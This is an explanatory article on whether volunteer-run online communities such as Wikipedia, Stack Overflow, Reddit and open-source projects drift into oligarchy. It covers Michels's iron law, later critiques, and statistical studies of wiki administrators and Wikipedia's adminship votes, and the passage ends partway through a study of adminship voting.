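# Oligarchy and insider capture in volunteer-run online communities

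## What oligarchy and capture mean, and why Michels expected them

Wikipedia, Stack Overflow, the Debian operating system and thousands of internet forums run on the work of volunteers who choose their own tasks. Scholars call this way of making a shared good, such as an encyclopedia or a program, peer production. Anyone may join, but in many of these communities a small group comes to decide which contributions stay and who may take part. When that control lasts and the other members cannot easily remove the people who hold it, the community has become an oligarchy. Capture, a narrower term, means that a faction takes over a community's rules and offices and uses them for its own ends. Members can do this (insider capture), and so can an external interest such as a company or a government (outside capture).

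The sociologist Robert Michels argued in 1911 that a few people end up ruling every large organisation, however democratic it is at first. Scholars have disputed this "iron law of oligarchy" ever since, mostly as it applies to political parties and trade unions. Online communities let them study it in a new setting, because a wiki's software records every edit, and researchers have run a statistical test on 683 wikis.

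The dispute now also applies to AI, because developers have begun to invite members of the public to help set the rules for how AI systems behave. The question is whether the people who accept would keep their say or whether activists, power users and organised interests would displace them.

### Who holds the powers

On a wiki, any visitor can change almost any page. The software keeps earlier versions, so any visitor can also revert (completely undo) a change. Administrators are volunteers with extra technical powers to delete pages, lock them against editing and block users. Wikipedia's editors choose administrators from among themselves, by procedures that vary by language edition. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that operates the servers, can overrule the volunteers but leaves most daily decisions to them.

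On Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, members earn reputation points when others vote for their posts. At set totals, the software unlocks abilities such as editing other people's posts or voting to close a question. Members also elect moderators, who have stronger powers, and the company that owns the site has final authority.

In an open-source project, anyone may read the code and propose a change, but only a maintainer can accept it. The first maintainer is usually the founder, who decides who else gets that right. Members who dislike the outcome have an unusual remedy, because the licence allows them to copy the code and start a rival project, which programmers call forking.

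A forum on Reddit or Facebook has the simplest arrangement. Whoever opens the forum becomes its first moderator and picks the rest. Moderators can remove posts and ban members. The software gives ordinary members no way to vote moderators out, and only the platform company has authority over them.

### How delegation turns into rule

Michels wrote about organisations that start with elections. He had held various posts in the German Social Democratic Party, then the largest socialist party in the world. The party promised to make the German state democratic and claimed to be run democratically itself. Drochon explains in *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy* (2020) that Michels set out to show the party was governed no differently from the conservative parties it attacked. Michels's *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from his 1911 book *Political Parties*, contains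 the steps of the argument.

Michels's argument begins with size. A thousand members can meet regularly only with great difficulty, and ten thousand cannot meet at all, because no speaker's voice would reach them. Michels thought that even with better communications, nobody could assemble such a crowd as often as party business required. That argument is much weaker now, since a discussion on a wiki can stay open for weeks and needs no hall. His second reason holds up better. If Peter wrongs Paul, Michels observed, the other citizens cannot all rush over to look into it. An online community with hundreds of quarrels a month has the same problem, because somebody has to read through them.

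So the members delegate, but at first they closely restrict their delegates. Among Italian farm workers, the head of a league needed four-fifths of the votes to win office and could not open wage negotiations without written authority signed by every member. Any member could inspect the accounts, a rule meant both to prevent mistrust and to teach members enough bookkeeping to take over the leadership. Some early English trade unions rotated their delegates or drew them by lot. But such restraints make it harder for an organisation to act. Tolbert and Hiatt, in *On Organizations and Oligarchies*, cite the sociologist James Coleman on the dilemma that giving each member a veto protects everyone's rights but leaves the organisation unable to do anything.

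As delegates' duties grow more complicated, rotation and drawing lots become poor ways to fill the posts, so the organisation looks for skilled people and then begins to train them. The German party opened a school in Berlin in 1906 for those who wanted office in the party or the unions. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labour movement and 49 found posts in it as soon as the course ended. The other 40 went back to manual labour. Michels thought that such schools, against their founders' wishes, widened the gap between leaders and members.

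Drochon lists three resources that full-time leaders gain: they know things that members do not, they control the party's newspapers and can travel to meetings at its expense, and they are practised in politics. Michels describes the last at length, explaining that experienced deputies knew when to propose a motion and how to word a question so that a hostile majority voted their way. Leaders also learn more about the organisation's procedures over time, and Tolbert and Hiatt argue that the longer leaders stay, the more members lose by replacing them.

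Michels pictured the party as a pyramid. The people who vote for it form the base. Above them are the enrolled members, who number perhaps a tenth of the voters, or as few as a thirtieth, and most of whom don't go to meetings. Next come the members who do attend, then the officials, and finally an executive of half a dozen people. The smaller groups toward the top hold more of the power. Michels did not think that the leaders had to force this on anyone. He wrote that the majority grumbles now and then but "is really delighted" that others will look after its affairs.

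Entrenchment is the process by which people in office become hard to replace. Someone elected for one purpose gains, by custom, a claim to the post. Leaders who face criticism offer to resign, and the members, who cannot see how they would manage without them, give way. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialists in the Italian chamber resigned after a clash with their own rank and file over the general strike, and voters re-elected all but three. In parts of Germany, leaders took turns nominating one another as congress delegates. Newcomers waited a long time for influence, and a local branch might still regard someone as a "young" member after eight or ten years. When a youth movement appeared, the older leaders disliked it at first, then took charge of it through a committee on which they outnumbered the young two to one.

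Michels accepted that leaders fall, but he held that other leaders displace them and the mass of members is still led. None of this requires bad motives, and Michels named the "technical indispensability of leadership" as the principal cause. In a short commentary also called *The Iron Law of Oligarchy*, Reagle saw a likeness to Wikipedia in Michels's passage on leaders who arise spontaneously and serve without pay, then become stable and later irremovable.

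It is uncertain how far Michels's law can be trusted, because he based it on examples, many of them vivid, chiefly from socialist parties and unions. Drochon reports that Michels's own experience as an organiser came from Marburg, where the membership was small and consisted largely of artisans and independent craftsmen, including printing workers who deferred to university men. Max Weber, Michels's mentor, pointed out in a 1910 letter that industrial workers in big cities were more defiant. Readers also disagree about what Michels concluded. In *Democracy, Organization, Michels*, May reads the book as a favourable account of how well organisation and democracy can go together, which is close to the reverse of the usual reading.

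### Goal transformation is a separate claim

The discussion so far has been about who rules. Michels also claimed that rulers shift the organisation's goals towards their own interests and away from the members'. Later sociologists called this goal transformation, and it needs a separate argument.

Michels's argument was mainly about money. A worker who becomes a party official earns a living from the party, and losing the post would be "a financial disaster". The official lives among other officials and comes to feel loyal to the party itself. Leaders then avoid any action that might provoke the state into suppressing it. In a later edition, Michels used this argument to explain why Europe's socialist parties failed to oppose the First World War. On his account, the party had changed from a means into "an end-in-itself".

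The best-known later example, the March of Dimes, is milder. This American charity began in the 1930s and raised money for polio research. When scientists developed a vaccine in the 1950s, the charity had a full-time staff, long contracts for its premises and much skill in managing volunteers. Instead of closing, it turned to fighting birth defects, a goal it was far less likely ever to reach. Tolbert and Hiatt think studies of this kind hint that leaders have an interest in keeping the organisation alive, but they find much less sign that leaders exploit the members.

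In his letter, Weber also raised a problem for Michels's idea of goal transformation, though not for his claim about who rules. Michels assumed that the workers were revolutionary and the officials timid, but leaders can be more radical than their followers. Drochon argues that the rank and file wanted the party's turn from revolution to better living conditions, in which case the oligarchy was carrying out its members' wishes.

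In volunteer communities the two claims are even less closely linked. An unpaid administrator who loses office loses no salary, so the main motive Michels described is missing. Other motives could replace it, such as status, attachment to a place they helped build, political conviction or outside payment, but an investigator has to find evidence of them. A list of administrators who have served for fifteen years is evidence of entrenchment, but it does not show whether they have turned the project away from its purpose.

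### What counts as oligarchy

Michels never defined oligarchy well, which made his theory hard for later researchers to test. Some looked for oligarchy in an organisation's formal structure, while others inferred it from cautious policies. The sociologist Darcy Leach objected to both approaches in *The Iron Law of What Again?* (2005). A powerful elite may operate outside the formal structure, so a democratic constitution does not rule oligarchy out. A clique with radical aims can also dominate a group, so a drift towards caution is not a valid test.

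Leach calls a group an oligarchy when illegitimate power is concentrated "in the hands of an entrenched minority". Power may be formal, such as the power of an office, or informal, such as power based on reputation or friendship, and either kind can be legitimate or illegitimate. Leach meant the definition for organisations that are democratic at least in name. Legitimacy is hard to judge from a record of edits, but it is easier to check whether members have a working way to remove somebody. This is a fair proxy for legitimacy because members who could end a person's control and choose not to probably accept it.

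The definition separates oligarchy from participation inequality, the fact that a few members do most of the work. A member who writes a thousand articles about beetles doesn't gain power over anyone by doing so. A harder case would be a wiki where three editors hold no office but have enough spare time to watch every page and revert whatever they dislike, which in effect gives them a veto. Whether this is oligarchy depends on whether other members can appeal the reverts under the community's rules, and whether they ever succeed.

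Expertise should also be distinguished from oligarchy. Members often defer to the person who knows most, which is no cause for alarm as long as they can ask for reasons and refuse. But if only one maintainer understands the security code of a widely used program, the others may be unable to dismiss that person without wrecking the project, even if they have the right to. Leach's definition doesn't clearly settle whether this is oligarchy, because the power is concentrated and entrenched, but the maintainer may have done nothing illegitimate to get it. The answer would have to depend on how the maintainer behaves. A maintainer who refuses to document the code or train a successor is using the others' ignorance to stay in the position.

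Accepted leadership is the neighbouring concept that is hardest to distinguish from oligarchy. Some open-source founders carry the half-joking title of "benevolent dictator for life", and their projects' members seem content. If the members really do accept the founder and the founder's circle, Leach's definition does not count the project as an oligarchy. But people who objected have probably left, so a survey of those who stayed would find consent however badly the founder behaved. Without a procedure for removing the founder, nobody can tell whether the remaining members are content or just resigned to the founder's rule.

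Oligarchy and capture can also occur separately. Administrators whom nobody can remove form an oligarchy, but they may apply the rules for years as the members would wish. A faction that wins one election, rewrites a group of articles to suit its politics and loses the next vote has achieved capture, but held office too briefly to count as an oligarchy. The two combine when a faction takes office and uses its powers, especially the power to block opponents, to make its own removal impossible.

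### Elites in groups that have no offices

Michels believed that a loosely built organisation could not produce professional leaders, and he gave the anarchists as his example, although elsewhere he applied his law of oligarchy to anarchist organisations too. If organisation causes oligarchy, a group might hope to avoid it by refusing to organise. Parts of the American women's liberation movement tried this around 1970 and ran their groups without officers or formal procedure. Freeman (1972), a member of the movement, argued in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* that the attempt had failed.

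Freeman argued that no group is structureless, because people who meet for any length of time fall into patterns of who consults whom. A group can decide only whether to have a formal structure as well. If it has none, friendships take its place. Friends talk between meetings, share opinions and check with one another before a decision, and if theirs is the only such network, they are the group's elite whether they want to be or not. Freeman stressed that this is seldom a conspiracy, since they would be friends anyway.

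Only insiders know how such a group makes decisions. Joining this elite depends less on competence than on background, personality, and having enough free time to attend everything and cultivate a sponsor, which shuts out people who work full time. Because the other members did not give the elite its power, they cannot take it away, and the elite acts responsibly only if it wants to. Freeman proposed open, formal rules for making decisions. She expected these rules to stop any one informal network from having full control, but not to abolish such networks. She preferred a formal structure in which two or more networks compete, because the other members can then choose between them and make demands.

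Freeman did describe unstructured groups that work. They have one narrow task and a few similar members in constant contact, and more than one person can do each job, so nobody is indispensable. A new open-source project with five contributors may fit that description for a while, but a wiki with thousands of editors does not.

The essay rests on its author's observation of one movement, and people in that movement contested it. Cathy Levine, for one, thought Freeman's proposal would bring back the stifling bureaucracy that the small groups had formed to avoid. Tolbert and Hiatt also note later research that found participatory forms of organisation less ineffective than their reputation suggests. Still, Freeman explains how an oligarchy can form without anyone holding office, which Michels's account does not. *Structurelessness 2.0* applies the essay to feminist and queer movements and contends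 that hidden power matters even more now that they organise on the internet, which people have praised for its supposed lack of structure. On a wiki, for example, a few regulars could settle a question in a private chat before the public discussion opens, and the record would show a consensus without any sign of an elite.

### Power that comes with the software

Nathan Schneider, a media scholar at the University of Colorado Boulder, examines online communities before an elite has had time to form. In *Admins, mods, and benevolent dictators for life* (2022), Schneider argues that the main platforms give communities a narrow set of tools for managing themselves, and that these tools share a pattern of "implicit feudalism", in which the person who starts a group has complete control over it and ordinary members have none. According to the article's preprint, the main check on quality is competition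 between fiefdoms, and the platform company has absolute power over them all.

Schneider's *Implicit feudalism* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2021) contrasts online communities with a garden club to which his mother belonged. The club's written rules are formal and full of "shall", which is not how its members normally talk, but members can turn to them when they need to make a decision or settle a conflict. Schneider writes that most neighbourhood garden clubs have something similar, while most online communities do not. Hardly anybody has voted in an election for a Facebook group or sat on a jury for a project on GitHub, the site where many open-source programmers keep their code.

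This differs from Michels's account, in which members begin with all the power and lose it as the organisation grows. On the kind of forum Schneider describes, members never had that power, whether the group has twelve people or a million. Schneider's essay for The Conversation, *Why the future of democracy could depend on your group chats*, suggests that online pile-ons make more sense given that people cannot elect a new administrator; public outrage is one of the few means left to them. They can also leave, but how much that restrains a founder depends on what they would have to give up. Programmers who fork a project keep the code, while members who quit a forum lose its archive and the company of everyone who stays.

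Schneider's argument concerns what interfaces permit. It does not measure how often moderators abuse their position, and a moderator with absolute power may still consult the members constantly. The Social Science Research Council's description of *Governable Spaces*, Schneider's book on the subject, includes the bolder claim that such defaults make people more tolerant of authoritarian politicians, which would need a different kind of evidence. The narrower thesis fits forums and small code projects well, but it fits Wikipedia and Stack Overflow less well because both hold elections. The result also may not count as oligarchy under Leach's definition, which applies to groups that profess to be democratic, because a forum's founder may never have promised democracy.

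### The printers' union

Michels ended his book less bleakly than the iron law suggests. Drochon points to two "palliatives" that Michels expected democracy itself to produce: better education, which helps members criticise their leaders, and competition between rival oligarchies. The most famous exception to the law depended on competition.

In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied the International Typographical Union, an American printers' union, and interviewed more than 400 of its members. They agreed with Michels that organisations tend towards oligarchy, and they wanted to know why this union had resisted. It had two lasting factions that opposed each other openly, its main offices changed hands fairly often, and ordinary members took an interest in union politics.

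Tolbert and Hiatt summarise the explanation. The union had grown out of local unions that valued their autonomy, and events early in its history had made open opposition respectable. Several rules then protected opposition. Members could force a referendum, so the leaders did not fully control the agenda. Members also elected their leaders directly, rather than through representatives whose votes a leader could more easily collect. Officials earned little more than working printers, which made losing office bearable. Printers also worked odd hours, so they spent their free time together and talked about the union.

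That last condition may explain why referenda worked better for the printers than for the German socialists. Michels judged the socialists' referenda a failure because the members lacked the knowledge and the time. The printers perhaps did better because they already argued about the questions with one another and had two factions to tell them what was at stake. This is conjecture, and Tolbert and Hiatt warn that a study of one union cannot show how much each condition contributed. Research on worker-owned cooperatives, which they also review, offers some support. Joyce Rothschild-Whitt found in 1979 that the lasting cooperatives kept differences in reward small, as the printers had. They also rotated jobs, so that no one could hoard the knowledge that made Michels's leaders indispensable, and they made all key decisions together, which very large groups cannot do.

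Volunteer communities automatically meet the condition about pay, and some elect their officers directly, but they mostly lack a standing opposition. Wikipedia has no parties, and its rules discourage editors from recruiting like-minded people to a discussion. This makes it harder for a faction to pack a vote, but also for discontented members to organise against the people in office.

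## Testing the iron law on 683 wikis

Michels's party and the printers' union were single cases, so neither could show whether growth itself concentrates power. In *Laboratories of Oligarchy*, Shaw and Hill (2014) tested this using the complete edit records of 683 wikis. They concluded that wikis become more oligarchic as they attract contributors. Their results mostly support this, but two of the three effects are tiny, and all three could have explanations other than oligarchy.

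### The wikis and the hypotheses

All 683 wikis ran on Wikia (now called Fandom), a company that hosts wikis on almost any subject. Jimmy Wales, the founder of Wikipedia, and Angela Beesley, one of its most active early contributors, started the company in 2004. Some of its largest wikis covered video games such as World of Warcraft or television series such as Lost. Volunteers wrote the content, and anyone could open an account. Every wiki used the same software as Wikipedia, so Shaw and Hill could count the same things on all of them.

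Their data covered 76,473 wikis up to April 2010. Most were hardly communities, since the median wiki had six contributors. Theories of oligarchy concern large groups, so they ranked the wikis by number of contributors, kept the top one percent and discarded those with corrupted records. The smallest of the remaining 683 had 69 contributors. The median wiki had 218 contributors and seven administrators. They divided each wiki's history into weeks, which gave 146,858 "wiki-weeks", or about four years per wiki. The results were similar when they used only the 300 or the 100 largest. The sample leaves out wikis that never grew, including any whose founders drove people away in the first month, so it cannot be used to measure how often that happens.

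The study's first hypothesis was that a wiki becomes less likely to appoint a new administrator as it gains contributors. The software doesn't limit the number of administrators, and adding one takes no extra resources, so wikis have no technical reason to stop. The second was that, as a wiki grows, administrators make more of the edits to "project" pages, where members write policies and debate deletions. Most wikis let any member edit these pages, so an administrator's influence there is largely informal.

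The first two hypotheses were about who rules, and the third was about goal transformation. Shaw and Hill reasoned that if leaders bend a wiki towards their own interests, administrators should revert experienced contributors' work more often as the wiki grows. They counted as experienced anyone with at least five unreverted edits and no more than a quarter of all their edits reverted. This was meant to exclude vandals and spammers, whom administrators revert for good reason.

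### The regression

Shaw and Hill tested each hypothesis with a regression, a method that estimates how an outcome varies with one quantity while others stay fixed. All three regressions share this form:

*Y* = β₀ + β₁ ln(accounts) + β₂ week + β₃ week² + β₄ ln(pages) + β₅ ln(administrators) + β₆ ln(editors) + β₇ ln(edits) + *u* + ε

*Y* is the outcome in a given week. For appointments, it is the logarithm of the odds that the wiki adds an administrator. For the other two hypotheses, it is the logarithm of a count, either of administrators' edits to project pages or of their reverts of experienced contributors. The natural logarithm, written ln, turns every doubling into a step of the same size and keeps a few very large wikis from dominating the estimates.

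The quantity of interest is *accounts*, the number of registered accounts that have ever edited the wiki, and β₁ measures its effect. The other terms are controls:

- *Week* is the wiki's age. Large wikis tend to be old, so without this term an effect of age could pass for an effect of size. The squared term lets the effect of age strengthen or fade over time.
- *Pages* is the amount of material that somebody has to look after.
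- *Administrators* is the number the wiki already has, since a wiki with twenty may need another one less than a wiki with two.
- *Editors* and *edits* count the people active that week and the changes they made, because a busy week produces more of everything.
- *u* is a separate baseline for each wiki, which allows for some wikis being freer with appointments throughout their history, and ε is what the model leaves unexplained.

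The project-page regression also controls for the total number of edits to project pages that week, so that β₁ reflects the administrators' part in the work rather than growth in the work. The revert regression likewise controls for the total number of edits by experienced contributors, since more edits give administrators more to revert.

For appointments, β₁ is −0.210. Doubling the accounts adds ln 2, or 0.693, to ln(accounts), so the log-odds change by −0.210 × 0.693 = −0.146. This multiplies the odds by e^(−0.146), or about 0.86. For the two counts, doubling the accounts multiplies the outcome by 2^β₁.

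| Weekly outcome | β₁ | Effect of doubling the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a new administrator | −0.210 | multiplied by about 0.86 |
| Administrators' edits to project pages | 0.025 | about 1.7% more |
| Administrators' reverts of experienced contributors | 0.045 | about 3.2% more |

Chance alone would very rarely produce coefficients like these, but with so many observations even a trivial effect can be statistically significant. Only the effect on appointments is sizeable. Wikis appointed administrators in 2,911 of the wiki-weeks, or 2%. If a wiki had a 2% chance of an appointment in a given week, that chance would fall to about 1.7% after its accounts doubled.

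Shaw and Hill describe the other two effects as far larger. In the accepted manuscript, dated 4 March 2014, they write that a 1% rise in accounts goes with a 3% rise in administrators' project edits and a 5% rise in their reverts. The coefficients, 0.025 and 0.045, do not support this. Because both sides of the regression are in logarithms, a coefficient of 0.025 means that 1% more accounts goes with 0.025% more edits. Shaw and Hill seem to have rounded the coefficients to 0.03 and 0.05 and then read these as 3% and 5%, which overstates the effects about a hundredfold. On their reading, doubling the accounts would multiply administrators' project edits by about eight and their reverts by about thirty. The manuscript's charts show no such increases, and they concede that the predicted effects amount to "fractions of edits per week". Their short version for a 2014 conference has the same two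 misreadings.

The manuscript's text is also inconsistent with its results table on existing administrators. According to the text, wikis with many administrators are less likely to add another, "as expected". In the table the coefficient is +0.666, so doubling the number of administrators multiplies the odds of a further appointment by about 1.6. The positive coefficient is plausible, since wikis that appoint administrators freely will have many of them and will probably keep appointing more.

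Even the 1.7% and 3.2% are approximate. Nobody edited a project page in roughly four-fifths of the weeks in that regression, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Shaw and Hill must have added a constant to each count before taking logarithms, most likely one, in which case the percentages apply to the count plus one.

### Other explanations for the pattern

The number of accounts that have ever edited a wiki can only go up, so someone who fixed one typo in 2005 and never returned still counts in 2010. The regression holds the current week's editors and edits fixed, so β₁ in effect compares wikis that are equally busy now but have had different numbers of contributors over time. The wiki with more past contributors has lost more of them. It may appoint fewer administrators because insiders exclude newcomers, or because it has trouble keeping anyone long enough to promote them.

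Ordinary growth would raise the other quantities too. If a wiki doubled its accounts, pages, weekly editors and weekly edits but kept the same administrators, the table's coefficients imply that its odds of an appointment would rise by about 10%, leaving its age aside. The regression therefore suggests that appointments fail to keep pace with membership, leaving each administrator with authority over more people, but it doesn't show that growing wikis stop appointing administrators. This pattern fits Michels's theory, though it is a weaker finding than a closed elite.

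The phrase "as wikis grow" is also problematic because the model draws only partly on changes within each wiki. Its baseline *u* is a random intercept, so it also draws on differences between large and small wikis. If the wikis that became large were unlike the others from the start, for instance because they covered commercial video games, β₁ could include some of that difference.

Shaw and Hill ran several checks on their result for project pages. Non-administrators' edits to these pages showed no significant link with the number of accounts. Administrators' share of project edits rose by about one and a half percentage points each time the number of accounts doubled. When Shaw and Hill ignored official status and counted everyone who edited project pages, that count fell slightly, by about 0.14% per doubling. These results point in the same direction, so the finding is less likely to be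 a fluke of one specification. But administrators may also make more of the edits because they archive old discussions and tidy up after votes, work that others are glad to avoid.

The evidence for goal transformation is the weakest of the three. A revert shows that two people disagreed about a page, but not that their interests differ, because the administrator may have removed an outdated score, a duplicate paragraph or an honest mistake. Five surviving edits is a low threshold for calling an editor experienced. The definition also doesn't exclude administrators, so the count includes administrators reverting each other.

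Shaw and Hill did not test whether ordinary members, like administrators, revert experienced contributors more often as a wiki grows. If they do, the cause may be that a fuller encyclopedia leaves fewer easy improvements to make and more to argue about. The manuscript's one worked example, a wiki about the city of Seattle, only partly fits the iron law. It had appointed no new administrators since late 2005, but its administrators' reverts of experienced contributors had slowed by 2010.

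Shaw and Hill defend the small effects by citing research showing that a single revert can discourage a contributor. That research mostly concerns newcomers, but their measure covers established contributors. They accept that one extra revert every several weeks "might not be felt as a stark shift into oligarchy".

### Appointments and turnover

Shaw and Hill conclude that a small group "present at the beginning" monopolises positions of authority. None of their three regressions tests this, because none follows individual administrators or records when they joined. They also counted appointments but not departures. An administrator who lost interest in 2006 may still have held the title in 2010, so a wiki with seven administrators might have had only one who still logged in. They also did not record whether members could remove an administrator, which would test entrenchment more directly.

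In *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit*, Smith and Hill (2026) followed 316 Reddit communities from September 2020 to May 2022, comparing snapshots taken about a month apart. At least one moderator had joined or left between snapshots in 31% of comparisons, and a written rule had changed in 10%. These changes were more common when members complained more about the moderators, but had little or no clear connection with departures by active members. The study compared each community with itself over time, which avoids the 2014 study's mixing of large and small groups.

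Moderators have near-absolute power on Reddit, so this is more change than one might expect. But Smith and Hill chose communities that had experienced conflict, which they found by searching a forum where Reddit users follow other people's quarrels. Quieter communities may change less. Smith and Hill's measure also counts every arrival and departure equally. A founder who stays for fifteen years and replaces junior moderators every few months would produce a high rate of change without giving up any control. Complaints may be associated with change because moderators respond to them, or because an unpopular change provokes them.

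### Who gets to change the rules

Administrators matter less if ordinary members can rewrite the rules that administrators apply. Konieczny (2009), in *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet*, examined this on English Wikipedia by tracing one policy, Verifiability, from its creation in August 2003 to the end of 2006. The policy requires information in articles to come from reliable published sources. About 255 registered editors had changed the page, but only 81 had changed its substance or fought over such changes. Konieczny treated power as the ability to make a lasting change, and counted an editor as the winner of a dispute if their version was still in place and unchallenged a week after the last clash.

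Other editors challenged 41% of administrators' substantive changes, compared with 67% of non-administrators'. This advantage mostly disappeared once a dispute had begun, with 18% of administrators' challenged changes surviving the week, compared with 13% for everyone else. Administrators also had disputes with one another. Across the 81 editors, Konieczny found no significant correlation between being an administrator and winning. Activity on the policy's discussion page was the best predictor, explaining 28% of the variation in one type of dispute. The other models explained about a tenth. Konieczny concluded that active and experienced editors might be forming an informal oligarchy, though one with very limited powers.

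Konieczny suggested several forces that slow oligarchy on Wikipedia. The site archives its policy debates in public, so leaders cannot control information as Michels's party officials did. The number of administrators is not capped. They are unpaid and spend much of their time working on articles alongside other editors, which resembles the printers' union. Editors can also fork the whole encyclopedia, and that threat restrains the founder. These explanations are reasonable, but the figures on Verifiability do not test them. Konieczny also listed contrary signs, including the lack of an easy way to recall administrators and the tiny number of editors who helped write a central policy.

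The study was small. Most of the 81 editors had made between one and three relevant changes, so their success rates could take only a few values, such as 0, 50 and 100%, and the study could easily have missed a real advantage for administrators. Konieczny was a Wikipedia administrator while conducting the study. The analysis stops in December 2006, when Wikipedia was still growing and had had little time to become entrenched.

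Only 14% of the disputed changes survived the following week. Nineteen of the 81 editors only challenged other people's changes. So whoever defended the existing text had the advantage, whether or not they were an administrator, and they mainly needed the patience to keep watching the page.

That fits the findings of *The Evolution of Wikipedia's Norm Network* (Heaberlin and DeDeo, 2016), which mapped Wikipedia's rules. Heaberlin and DeDeo started from the page "Assume good faith" and followed links to 1,976 pages of policies, guidelines and commentary. They measured each page's centrality, which is roughly the chance that a reader who clicks links at random will arrive there. For pages that existed in 2001, centrality in 2001 and in 2015 had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation. More than half the policies and guidelines were in place by May 2005, when the number of active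 editors was still under a fifth of its peak. Verifiability ranked second in centrality, and editors had written most of the top twenty before 2004, when the community was less than 3% of its peak size.

People who arrived later worked under rules that a few early members had written. Heaberlin and DeDeo regard this as consistent with the iron law, and they give an example of how it could favour insiders. If the first editors were mostly students with flexible hours, they might have written rules that reward quick replies, which would disadvantage people with fixed working hours in every later argument. But they also offer explanations that don't involve domination. The early rules may simply have been good, or later editors may have joined because they agreed with them. Age alone didn't make a page important, as many old pages remained obscure.

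A page can stay at the centre of the network while editors rewrite it, so centrality is a poor guide to whether its content has changed. Registered users edited Verifiability more than a thousand times in its first three and a half years. *The Evolution and Consequences of Peer Producing Wikipedia's Rules* (2017) draws on 725,000 revisions to 2,012 pages of rules and discussion and describes rule-making as ongoing. Heaberlin and DeDeo also collected only pages that still existed in August 2015. Their data omits any early rules that editors had deleted by then, which makes the network look more stable than it was.

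Even if the rules did persist, many of the people who wrote Verifiability in 2003 could have left long ago, and an oligarchy needs current members who hold power. The findings are therefore better evidence that the rules became entrenched than that a group of editors did. Old rules can help keep long-serving editors in power if those editors know them best and use them against newcomers, but a map of links cannot detect that.

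Some evidence from outside wikis suggests that written rules do not favour those in charge. *Deconstructing written rules and hierarchy in peer produced software communities* (2022) used software to analyse the rules of projects at the Apache Software Foundation, which supports open-source programs. More of the rules applied to ordinary participants than to administrators, but those rules were no more restrictive. This counts against the idea that insiders write harsher rules for everyone else, though it leaves open whether they enforce the rules evenly.

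### Growth or decline

Nobody appears to have repeated Shaw and Hill's test on a new set of wikis. An earlier version of the test appears in Hill's 2013 doctoral thesis, *Essays on volunteer mobilization in peer production*, so the thesis, the article and the conference paper count as one piece of evidence. There has also been little research on the people who hold office. *Fueling Volunteer Growth* (2026) describes rigorous studies of Wikipedia's administrators as "notably sparse".

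The closest thing to a follow-up, *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026), covers one very large wiki, English Wikipedia, from January 2001 to July 2025. Among other things, it examines edits to the same category of project pages that Shaw and Hill used. Participation in governance declined relative to work on articles, and a shrinking core of editors did a growing share of the governance work.

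Reeves and colleagues measured participation inequality, not who holds power, so this finding doesn't by itself confirm the iron law. The timing also seems to conflict with Michels's theory. Wikipedia's active population stopped growing in 2007 and then declined, as Heaberlin and DeDeo note. If size causes oligarchy, a shrinking community should at least stop concentrating its governance in fewer hands. By Shaw and Hill's measure, however, Wikipedia never stopped growing, because they count every account that has ever edited.

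The concentration could therefore come from age or decline as much as from size. When volunteers leave, those who remain take over the committees and the disputes, whether or not they want them. Telling these causes apart would require following many wikis through their decline, but Shaw and Hill's data stop in April 2010, when their median wiki was less than four years old.

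## How Wikipedia chooses and removes its administrators

When a wiki stops appointing administrators, insiders may be shutting others out, or nobody else may want the work. Researchers can investigate both explanations on English Wikipedia, whose archive of votes on administrator candidates goes back to 2003. The Wikimedia Foundation has also surveyed eligible editors who have never applied.

### A week of public votes

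Until 2024, the only way to become an administrator on English Wikipedia was a "request for adminship". Editors can nominate themselves or accept someone else's nomination. According to the May 2024 version of Wikipedia's requests for adminship page, a candidate needs only 500 edits and 30 days' experience, though voters usually expect far more. For at least seven days, other editors question the candidate and post signed votes to support, oppose or stay neutral, normally with a short reason. Anyone may comment, but only editors who meet the same 500-edit standard may vote.

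A request for adminship is officially a discussion, not a vote. A bureaucrat, one of a few editors whom the community trusts to grant administrator rights, reads it and decides whether there is a consensus. In practice, the outcome usually depends on the percentage of support, leaving out neutral votes. Most candidates above 75% pass and almost all those below 65% fail. Between the two, bureaucrats use their judgement, and they are supposed to give a reasoned comment more weight than a bare "yep".

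This discretion could let a few officials favour their friends, but it affects few cases. *Endorsement Without New Evidence* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) counted 241 candidates who finished with between 65% and 75% support in the process's first decade. They made up about 6% of all candidates, and bureaucrats promoted only a tenth of them. Exceptions are controversial. In 2008 a bureaucrat restored a former administrator who had only 63% support and had once deleted an article by Jimmy Wales. The Signpost, a newspaper that Wikipedia's editors write, covered the mixed reaction in *Controversial RfA results in resysopping of ^demon* (2008).

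### Later voters add less evidence

In Wikipedia's administrator elections, a voter who writes "Support per nom", meaning "for the nominator's reasons", counts as much as one who has spent an evening reading the candidate's edits. Even a candidate with 95% support may therefore have had little independent checking. Chen and colleagues analysed 198,275 votes from 4,003 elections held between 2003 and 2013 to find out how much checking lies behind such majorities.

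Their software used word lists to score each voter's reason on five qualities: strength of feeling (valence), certainty, specific detail, evidence such as links to edits or policies (grounding), and deferential phrases such as "per above" (compliance). They combined the scores as follows, where *z* is the number of standard deviations above the average:

informative conviction = |*z*(valence)| + *z*(certainty) + *z*(specificity) + *z*(grounding) − *z*(compliance)

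They then predicted this total from the direction of the vote, its decisiveness and the length of the comment. "Vote–text divergence" is how far a comment falls short of the prediction. A one-line comment that mentions five years of work on deletion requests has low divergence because it is short but specific. "Support per nom" has high divergence.

Divergence rose by 0.33 between the first voter in an election and the last. When Chen and colleagues controlled for differences between elections and for each voter's usual habits, the rise was 0.45, so careless voters arriving late do not explain it. The change was modest, however. Over an election, deferential language increased by 0.12 standard deviations and the use of evidence fell by 0.08.

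Chen and colleagues conclude that late voters defer because they find the evidence mostly covered and see little point in adding to it. The amount of text that previous voters had written predicted deference, and adding it to the regression reduced the effect of arriving late from 0.33 to 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Two results count against the explanation that late voters follow the crowd. Earlier deference did not predict later deference, and the effect of arriving late was weaker in landslides (0.25), where crowd-following should make it strongest, than in contested elections (0.45).

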